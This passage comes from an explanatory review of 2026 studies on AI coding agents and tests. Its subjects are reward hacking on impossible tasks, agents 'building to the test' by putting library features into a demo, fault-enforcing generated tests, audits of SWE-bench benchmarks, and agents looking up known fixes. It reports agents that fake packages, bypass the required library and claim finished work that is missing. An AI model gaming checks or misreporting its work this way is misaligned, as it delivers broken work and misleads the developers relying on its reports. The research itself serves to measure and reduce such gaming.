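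Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Averaged over the models, repeated attempts with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. This is the same trade-off as in the resampling calculations, except that the errors now include gaming as well as honest mistakes.

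Matter tried similar measures on the fabricated packages. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16 per model, in which the agent faked the package.

| Instructions and tools | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against reward hacking, with the tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with an explicit ban on stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
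| Strict prompt adapted from ImpossibleBench | 3 | 0 |
| Strict prompt, the tool, and an automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

With the strict prompt alone, Qwen3.5-Plus mostly avoided faking the package but did not give up, and 13 of its runs continued to the 60-step limit. The full combination gave it a way to finish. In SetupX, the same combination worked once the agent could report a problem through the same kind of tool call as its other actions. Repo2Run's own prompt stressed passing the tests and repeated this after every step. Even with the combination, Qwen3.5-Plus continued to fake the package there until Matter replaced that prompt and removed the reminder.

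The samples are small (two impossible projects and 16 runs per cell), so the differences between the best conditions could be due to chance. Matter also cites Francesca Gomez's experiment with eight models, in which a policy and a reporting channel together reduced reward hacking from 23.6% to 5.3%.

The rates in these experiments run from under 1% to 100%, and none of them estimates how often agents game tests in ordinary work. As *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) points out, ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when there is no honest solution, while the newer benchmark measures whether it takes a shortcut when an honest solution exists. Zhao and colleagues report that, on the newer benchmark, additional training with reinforcement learning raised the rate of such shortcuts from 0.6% to 13.9%.

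### A perfect score for an unused library

In the impossible tasks, the tests are wrong or the agent cannot pass them honestly. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied agents that had sound tests and an achievable task. The agents were asked to reproduce a Microsoft component that displays tables on web pages, as a reusable library (a package of code that other programs can call). The original uses the React web framework, and the new version had to use another framework, Angular. The original served as the specification, so an agent could settle any question about the required behaviour by reading or running it.

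A suite of 222 tests checks the result by operating a table in a web browser. A library has no web page of its own, so the tests need a demo, a small application that uses the library to show tables. When a test clicks a column heading, the demo should call the library's sorting code, and the test checks that the rows have changed order.

Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, under three conditions:

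- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent could run the tests, without that caution and with some other guidance removed.

Each model did three runs under each condition, for a total of 18. The tests were visible in that the agent saw their names and whether they passed, but it could not read their code. Every run used the same task description, which required reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

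The paper then audited four functions in each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. For each function, it checked whether the demo called the library or contained its own copy of the behaviour.

| Model and condition | Scores out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | No usable demo |
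| Claude Opus 4.7, tests with caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests without caution | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | No usable demo |
| GPT-5.5, tests with caution | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 2; the third run had no demo |
| GPT-5.5, tests without caution | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, both agents delivered real libraries with 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours missing. With the tests, scores were almost perfect, but in 7 of the 11 runs with a demo, at least one of the four functions worked only because the agent had written it into the demo. The library either had its own version, which nothing called, or lacked the function altogether. Similarly, an agent might put a refund rule into a sample checkout page and deliver a refund module that no page used. Every test of the sample page would pass, but a shop that installed the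 module would not be using the code that had passed.

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues replaced the bodies of library functions with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. One GPT-5.5 run and one Claude run had each scored 222 overall and passed all 29 tests for resizing columns. Disabling resizing in Claude's library made 12 of those tests fail, but all 29 still passed when it was disabled in GPT-5.5's library, because the tests had been exercising the copy in the demo. They repeated this for all 12 functions that the audit had found present in a library but unused, and no score changed. In three comparison cases where the demo did use the library, tests failed as expected.

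Claude bypassed the library less often than GPT-5.5 did. It kept the demo connected to the library in four of its six runs with access to the tests, and both failures came when the instructions omitted the caution. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library under both sets of instructions. In one run it delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, yet in its closing message it listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts. The only GPT-5.5 run in this group that avoided the problem never ran the tests, took about nine minutes and scored 161. With three runs per condition, these differences could partly be due to chance, and the second and third conditions differ in more than the one sentence of caution.

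The agents in the runs without tests left no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library. This weakens the comparison with those runs, because the audit could not have caught an agent's own demo bypassing the library. One of the researchers' demos was also found to supply behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

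Ma and colleagues call their finding "building to the test" rather than reward hacking. In their view, reward hacking usually refers to exploiting a flawed measure, whereas these tests are sound and any correct library, with a demo that uses it, would pass all 222. The behavior is still gaming in the broader sense, because the task asked for a working library and not just a working demo.

Ordinary incompetence does not explain the failure well. The agents built working libraries when they had no tests, and Claude worked longer with the tests, for one to nearly four hours instead of under half an hour. The paper leaves open whether the failure is one of integrity or competence. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that the agent knowingly worked to the tests. But the closing messages describe complete libraries, which suggests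 that it may not have noticed what was missing.

More held-out tests of the same kind would not have caught this, because they would have run in a browser against the same demo, which worked. A check on where the behaviour came from exposed the problem, and a person who understood why the task asked for a library would have known to check that. The researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and makes both the agent and the original component, although the models come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers' results are unfavourable to the product.

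### Code that gets worse between tests

Access to the tests also affected work that no test checked. Without the suite, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run, and all three libraries included the file needed to publish them as a package. In its six runs with the suite, it wrote no tests and left out that file, even when the library was sound.

Such omissions matter when somebody has to change the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the specification changed. The benchmark has 36 problems, with a total of 196 checkpoints at which tests check the program. Code from 15 agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects and, on the paper's measure of structural decay, 2.0 times as eroded. The human projects also deteriorated over time, but less often and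 by smaller amounts.

According to Orlanski and colleagues, agents passed checkpoints while their code became longer and more eroded with each round. But the best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints, and none solved a whole problem from start to finish. The study also compared the agents' code with human projects, but these were different programs with different histories, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the agents and how much from the tasks.

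## Experiments on tests written by AI

In the experiments on gaming, the tests existed before the agent started work. A team building something new may have only a written specification, so the agent has to write the tests as well as the code. Its tests can miss a fault because they omit the input that would expose it or because they check for the wrong answer. Experiments published in 2026 have measured both failures, mostly separately.

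### Tests written from a specification

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a specification without any code and asked them to write a complete test suite. The benchmark covers 165 open-source command-line programs written in Rust, Go, C or C++, such as text-processing tools and disk utilities. Each has a working version that serves as the reference program, and a reference test suite. The median reference suite has 679 tests.

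To measure how much the agents' test suites miss, Egashira and colleagues needed mutants, faulty programs that each break one known requirement. Ordinary mutation tools change operators or constants anywhere in the code, and the result may not violate the specification. The researchers therefore started from the specifications, which have a median of 23 sections. For each section, they picked up to six reference tests of the behavior it describes, and a coding agent altered the reference program to make one of those tests fail. They kept the best three candidates per section and had an agent narrow the changes further. Finally, they dropped any mutant that its intended test missed or that more than 20% of the other tests detected.

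In the finished benchmark, 73% of the mutants fail exactly one reference test. For the refund function, such a mutant might ignore the approval rule but otherwise work normally.

An agent could also have produced such a mutant by breaking the program only for the exact input in the test. In a trial without instructions to prevent this, one mutant misbehaved only when given three website names copied from the test. With the instructions, the mutant kept only the first of any three names, a mistake a programmer might make.

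Each program has 74 mutants on average. The mutation score counts only valid tests (those that pass on the reference program), because a test that always failed would otherwise be counted as detecting every mutant. The same agents also built each program from its specification, and the researchers ran the reference tests on these programs.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants detected | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
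|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. However, the last two columns are not on the same scale. A program passes a reference test by getting one thing right, whereas a suite detects a typical mutant only if it tests the one thing that is wrong. Even a random half of the reference suite would miss about half of the mutants that only one test detects. Claude Opus 5's score means that its suites missed 44.5% of these narrow violations. The suites wouldn't necessarily pass nearly half of all faulty programs, since a program with a gross fault would fail many tests.

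### Why the suites miss faults

Many of the agents' suites check each feature in its simplest form and leave out combinations of inputs. The `run` command of ast-grep, a program in the benchmark that searches code for patterns, should accept several files, but one mutant reads the first file and ignores the second.

Suppose a.js and b.js each contain one match. A test that searches only a.js finds one match with either the correct program or the mutant, so it passes on both. A test that searches both files should find two matches, but with the mutant it finds only one and fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite ran the command only with a single file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5's suite included a test with two files and caught it.

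In SpecBench, agents wrote programs that failed when features had to work together. If an agent's own tests also leave out combinations of features, those tests are weakest where its code is most likely to break.

Other tests use the right input but check too little. One mutant produced a script for the Zsh shell instead of Elvish. Claude Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed. The "not None" assertion in the refund suite has the same weakness.

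The size of a test suite also matters, but extra tests help only if they test something new. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites had about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites, and it scored lower on longer specifications. Setting the same model to reason for longer raised its score from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost. But Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites had and still missed 44.5% of the mutants. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), a study of AI-written tests for single Java methods, found only a weak relationship between the number of tests in a suite and its mutation score.

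An unclear specification does not explain the low scores. Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the reference program to run, so it could look up the right output for any input. Its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The reference program removed the oracle problem for this task, but the test suites still lacked the inputs needed to expose most of the mutants.

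Pooling suites from different models helped little. Claude Opus 5's suites detected 54% of all the mutants, and adding suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the total to 59%. The total would have been about 82% if the three models' suites had missed mutants independently. Instead, they tended to miss the same mutants, much as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same inputs.

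These specifications are unusually helpful to a test writer. An agent derived them from the reference tests, so they describe every behavior that those tests check. The researchers then had agents build programs and write tests from each draft, and revised the draft until it caused fewer than 5% of the test failures. On 30 programs that their developers had documented extensively, GPT-5.6 Sol detected 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the benchmark's specification and 4.0% when it worked from the developers' documents. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a test writer can't test requirements that the documents leave out.

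Scores on ordinary projects could therefore be lower, but they could also be higher because some real faults are broader than these mutants. Because the reference program defines correct behavior, a test that exposed a bug in that program would count as invalid.

### Four outcomes for a generated test

TestSuiteBench gives the agent no code to copy, but in everyday work the code usually comes first and may be wrong. A regression test records what a program does now, so it fails if a later change breaks that behavior. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) of the University of Luxembourg had a model write regression tests for pull requests that contained a fault, then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

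Four outcomes are possible. In this illustration, the faulty refund function has the $5,000 limit, the correct one has the $500 limit, and none of the refunds has a manager's approval.

| | Passes on the correct code | Fails on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | Weak: $80 returns "paid" | Fault-enforcing: $800 returns "paid" |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | Fault-revealing: $800 returns "held" | Invalid: $80 returns "held" |

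A developer who has only the faulty code can't tell a weak test that misses the fault from a test that enforces it, because both pass. When a test fails, the developer also can't tell from the result alone whether the code or the test is wrong.

Tools that generate tests usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. This rule removes wrong tests when the code is correct, but when the code is faulty, it removes every test that reveals the fault.

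Letting the model revise failing tests can make matters worse. Suppose its test correctly expects "held" for an $800 refund, but the function returns "paid", so the model changes the expected value to "paid". The test that exposed the fault now passes only if the fault remains. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also warns that filtering may discard useful tests and that assertions can agree with faulty code.

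### How often generated tests enforce a fault

Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 merged pull requests: 50 from the scientific-computing library SciPy, 50 from IBM's quantum-computing framework Qiskit and 45 from the data-analysis library pandas. They treated the merged code as correct and made 60,780 mutants of it, each with one small fault in or near a function the pull request changed.

They kept a mutant only if the project's own tests missed it, because a team would not normally merge a fault that its tests had caught. To exclude changes with no visible effect, they also required that a language model, shown the original and mutated functions, could write a test that distinguished the two. About 17,500 mutants remained.

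Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote a test for each mutant. The researchers gave it the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the difference between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six rounds to produce a test that executed the changed lines and passed on the faulty code. The researchers kept tests that still failed when the rounds ran out, although existing tools would discard them. Otherwise, they could not have recorded any fault-revealing tests.

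| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault outnumbered those that revealed it by between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. Tests that enforce the fault make up a larger share of the tests a team would merge than of all the tests written, because teams usually discard every test that fails. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault.

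The individual rates are imprecise because a few pull requests account for many of the cases. SciPy's 16.9%, for instance, has a 95% interval of 8.4% to 26.2%. The problem was still widespread, since at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test in 92 of the 145 pull requests.

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. Depending on the project, 37–57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. A reviewer who knew the library might well question such a test, but the study simulates a developer who merges passing tests without reading them.

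In the screening step, the model could see the correct function and wrote a test that detected each fault. That task was easier because the model was looking for a known difference, but the result suggests that the later low rate of fault-revealing tests was mostly due to a lack of information about the intended behavior, rather than the difficulty of the faults.

### Tests written from code with real bugs

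The faults in these pull requests were artificial. The researchers inspected the tests that revealed faults by hand and found that many had caught obvious, unrealistic changes. The experiment also can't separate the model's tendency to copy the code from the effect of revising each test until it passes.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen avoided both limits in a companion study. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) uses 318 Java methods with real bugs from open-source projects, each in a buggy and a corrected version. In the main experiment, 11 models wrote tests from one version or the other, and the tests did not have to pass.

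| Code shown to the model | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

When the AI could see the bug, fault-enforcing tests became eight times as common and fault-revealing tests fell by almost two-thirds. So the copying also happens with natural faults. The two kinds of test were almost equally common, though, whereas Charoosaei and colleagues found far more fault-enforcing tests than fault-revealing ones. This suggests that revising tests until they pass causes much of that excess, although the studies also used different languages, models and kinds of fault.

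A more capable model may not solve the problem. The models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from corrected code also wrote the most fault-enforcing tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.90). A model that accurately works out what a method does will also reproduce the method's mistakes in its tests.

Hiding the buggy method's code from the models helped more. When the models saw the code, they wrote at least one fault-revealing test for 45 of the 318 methods on average. When they saw only the method's signature and its surrounding class, the average rose to 55. It reached 73 when Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had the model describe what the method was meant to do, then gave it that description instead of the code. Giving the model both the description and the code lowered the average to 52. The description was based on the buggy code and sometimes repeated the bug, so even the best arrangement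 missed more than three-quarters of the bugs.

Other work is more favorable to generated tests. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that AI-written tests detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while human-written tests detected 5. But the AI tests were generated at the time of a bug fix, with relevant context retrieved for the model, whereas the human tests were general-purpose. The study is evidence that AI can help guard against the return of a known bug. Charoosaei and colleagues were concerned with bugs that nobody has noticed. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which kept only hard-to-detect faults in AI-written code, concludes that people still have to check the expected results in generated tests. It adds that giving the model a description of the intended behavior might help slightly.

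Automatic test generators that predate the current coding agents, such as EvoSuite for Java and Pynguin for Python, have the same weakness because they also derive the expected results from what the program does. Charoosaei and colleagues therefore regard fault-enforcing tests as a problem of automated regression testing in general. A language model has an advantage over these generators because it can sometimes infer the intended behavior from a name or a comment. Some tools, such as TOGA and TOGLL, try to use this advantage. According to Konstantinou and colleagues, they take the test's set-up and inputs from EvoSuite and have a language model supply the assertion.

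### Wrong expectations that accumulate

A fault-enforcing test causes harm after the merge, when someone tries to fix the fault. If a developer notices the $5,000 limit and corrects it to $500, the test that expects "paid" for an $800 refund fails, and the developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. An agent told to fix the code and leave the test alone would restore the $5,000 limit.

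To see whether such tests disappear by themselves, Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of them through the projects' later pull requests. At each step they put the original fault into the newer code and ran the test with and without the fault. By the end of the history, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still passed only on the faulty version. The study dropped nearly all the others because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The generated tests came to detect the fault in only seven cases, all in pandas, and each time because a later code change had introduced a crash.

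The projects' own tests, which developers continued to extend, eventually detected the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 8% of the pandas cases and 6% of the Qiskit cases.

The wrong expectations persisted partly because a test keeps giving the same result when nobody changes the function it tests. The faults also never existed in the real projects, so no user could report them. In the experiment, ordinary development rarely removed wrong expectations as a side effect over a median follow-up of four to nine months, depending on the project. The experiment did not measure how long a team would take to notice a bug that affected its customers.

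The researchers also simulated projects that merge many faulty pull requests. They started with one fault, then went through the later pull requests and added another fault and its test wherever one was available, up to 24 at a time. The average SciPy simulation ended with 13 faults in the code, and 12 of them still had a working test that enforced them. Across the three projects, the share of faults with such a test ranged from 83% to 92%.

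The faults rarely interfered with one another. In about 45,000 checks, other faults made a fault-enforcing test fail only 55 times. The projects' own tests identified 14–30% of the accumulated faults, or 34–57% if every failure that appeared only with all the faults present counts as a detection. Charoosaei and colleagues call the experiment a deliberately adverse stress test because it added a fault at about every second pull request.

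In these simulations, the suite drifts even though the requirements stay the same and nobody edits an old test. Every merge adds tests that pass, and coverage may rise. Mutation testing would not expose the problem either. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen point out that it requires a suite that passes on the current code, so a team has to set aside any test that reveals an existing bug before calculating a score.

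Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that reviewers check expected values against the specification or the pull request description instead of the program's current output. They also suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code. They did not test either remedy, so it is unclear how many fault-enforcing tests a careful reviewer would catch.

### What an agent gains from its own tests

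Tests that are poor evidence for a reviewer could still help the agent while it works. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 5,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. People had screened the issues for quality, and an issue counts as resolved if the agent's patch passes the benchmark's own tests.

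In the 3,000 runs with the standard instructions, six models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the issues and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. The models also differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues ran four of them again with new instructions. They asked two models that nearly always wrote tests to write none, and two that wrote them less often to write at least one test file.

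| Model | New instruction | Issues resolved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine what a run costs. The two models told to write no tests used a third to a half fewer input tokens. None of the differences in resolved issues was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the tests were useless. The true change in the share of issues Kimi K2 Thinking resolved could plausibly be anywhere from a 6.4 percentage point loss to a 1.2 point gain. GPT-5.2 resolved the same number of issues as before, but 27 of them were issues it had previously failed, which offset 27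 that it no longer resolved.

Each model attempted each issue only once per set of instructions, and some of the original runs used a different version of the agent software. The models also did not always follow the instructions. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, still wrote test files for 30% of the issues when told to write none. An agent that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of testing as a whole.

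The contents of the test files help explain the small effect. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyze used more print statements than assertions. On issues that it resolved and wrote tests for, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 prints and 5 assertions per issue. A print lets the agent see what the code does and judge whether it is correct, which makes the agent the oracle. If a file with only prints were saved in a project's test suite, it would detect only crashes. More than half of the assertions compared a result with an exact expected value, but 15–20% were basic checks such as "not None".

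*REAgent* (2026), which describes an issue-fixing agent, reports a larger benefit from generated tests and says that even imperfect ones can substantially improve results on software tasks. The agent's tests were correct 23–46% of the time on average, compared with 13% for a simpler method. To count as correct, a test had to reproduce the original bug and pass once the known fix was in place. An incorrect test may still lead an agent to the right part of the code, but if used to decide whether to release a patch, it could block a correct one or let the bug through.

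## Audits of the test suites that grade coding agents

AI companies also reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study, when they released new models. Programmers wrote its tests and other programmers screened them, but auditors in 2025 and 2026 still found many tests that fail correct code and some that pass incomplete code.

### From merged pull request to graded task

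*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, describes how the benchmark's builders collected merged pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the developer's fix or the new tests.

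The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the agent's patch, which has to pass all of them. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the developer's fix, so they check the requested change. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch broke other features.

The developer wrote the new tests to confirm one particular fix. The refund rule, for example, doesn't require the function to return the word "held", but a developer who picked that word would naturally test for it. Another programmer, working only from the rule, might return "pending" or raise an error. Either version would hold back the money but fail the test. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the strong refund test is no longer complete when it grades code by people who never agreed on the word.

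This causes little trouble within a team, because the programmer sees the failure and changes the word or asks about it. But the agent can't see the test on a benchmark, and its patch counts as wrong.

### The 138 problems that a model kept failing

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks with this kind of fault. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. By early 2026 the best scores had stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

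OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asked the code-checking tool pylint to read Python type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A working fix without a function of that name failed with an import error.
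- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue did not mention. A pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues at once. The task described one of them, but the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Of the 138 problems audited, 82 (59.4%) were flawed. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so this is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of all 500, which would be the overall rate only if the 362 unaudited problems were all sound.

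Even so, 16% is well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025. They also started from failures, inspecting 40 of the 85 issues that none of the five best submissions at the time could solve, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to issues that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%. OpenAI had more reviewers and looked at more problems. Both estimates assume that a task is probably valid if agents pass it.

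Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, avoided that assumption by checking all 500 tasks. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models concluded that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. On tasks that earlier evidence had sorted, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Those were clear cases, so its accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. The method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

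Flagged tasks could simply be harder. To test this, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 failed patches from those submissions. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these must be wrong patches that passed only because the test was weaker. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, and most of the ones Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case. They therefore treat the effect on scores, 33 to 60 extra tasks per submission, as an upper limit.

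Other tests in the benchmark are too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite *SWE-ABS*, a project whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 top submissions. Weak tests and overly strict ones affect different patches, so their errors do not cancel out. Correcting for weak tests changed the rank of all 30 submissions, and correcting for overly strict ones changed the rank of 28.

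Strict tests also favor models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had a stake in the result because tests that fail correct code lower its models' scores, but the audit also exposed faults that OpenAI's own screening had missed.

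### The audit of SWE-bench Pro, step by step

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, created SWE-bench Pro. Its 731 public tasks also began as changes to real projects, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People added a list of requirements and interfaces to each task description to make the tasks fairer. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too.

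An automated filter first analyzed the instructions, tests and models' attempts for each task. It flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken.

OpenAI then reviewed those 286 tasks in two parallel ways. In one, investigator agents built on Codex worked in each task's repository, where they could run the tests, read nearby code and study the failed attempts. The agents made several independent passes, and a researcher then read their summaries and made the final judgment. In this review, OpenAI labeled 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

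In the other method, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged it from the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the filter's analysis. They labeled 249 tasks, or 34.1%, as broken. OpenAI rounds the two results to about 30%.

OpenAI concludes that the agents were cautious and missed some faults. Another possible reason for the difference is that the agents had read the surrounding code, which can make a vague description clear. The engineers' judgments overlapped in 74% of cases for the categories of fault that the agents' route reported. Neither route covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed.

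### Which faults lower a score and which raise it

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Here they are with the refund rule as the task.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests accept only the status "held" | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests expect an email to the manager, which the request never mentions | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests try only refunds below $500 | Raises them |
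| Misleading prompt | The request gives the limit as $5,000, but the tests expect $500 | Usually lowers them |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt in a task from the OpenLibrary project. The prompt called for one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

Low-coverage tests should most worry a team that uses its suite as a release gate. They are also the hardest to find from failures, because an incomplete patch that passes looks like any other success and leaves no error message to investigate. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. A programmer who audited 100 random Pro tasks and posted the results on a forum found lenient tests more often than any other problem.

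*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task, which was to add a cache, a store of recent results. The tests covered only what happens when the cache fails, so a cache that never saved or found a result would have passed.

### Why the estimates for one benchmark differ

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and the model developer Reflection AI, set out to repair the benchmark. Several others have estimated how much of it needs repair. Aggarwal and Hu ran their two judges on all the public tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score each task's tests so that only good ones would go into a new benchmark. Another programmer reported in a forum comment that they had audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

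| Audit | What it counted | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's audit on a forum | Tasks that are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Tasks with any of the four faults | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Tasks with any of the four faults | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tasks whose tests reject some reasonable, correct fix | 35% |
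| *SWEPatchTest* | Tasks that scored below 80 out of 100 for test quality | 37% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks that they repaired or removed | 66% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the audits counted. A task can reject one reasonable fix and still be solvable, so Aggarwal and Hu's share should be higher than the share of unsolvable tasks. Their judges also could not see the code, which sometimes settles a detail that the description leaves open. The 66% includes 223 tasks for which Dan and colleagues changed only files used in grading, such as a script that ran the whole project's tests when a few would do, so it is not an estimate of how often the benchmark gave a wrong grade. Still, every audit in the table found at least 15% of tasks faulty.

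Wrong grades do more damage when the tests supply the reward in training, because an agent can then lose reward for a correct patch. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. It counted a task's tests as too strict only if they actually rejected a specific alternative fix. By that standard, 1,091 tasks (48%) reject correct work, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed 963 of them.

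### Correct patches that the agent looked up

Even a correct patch can make a SWE-bench score misleading, because the tasks use old bugs whose fixes are already public, and an agent with internet access can find them.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used an auditing agent to read 731 recorded runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing agent wasn't told which runs had passed. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. In 9%, it searched the project's version history, which came with the task and already contained the fix.

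Jain then removed the history, blocked most internet access and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point.

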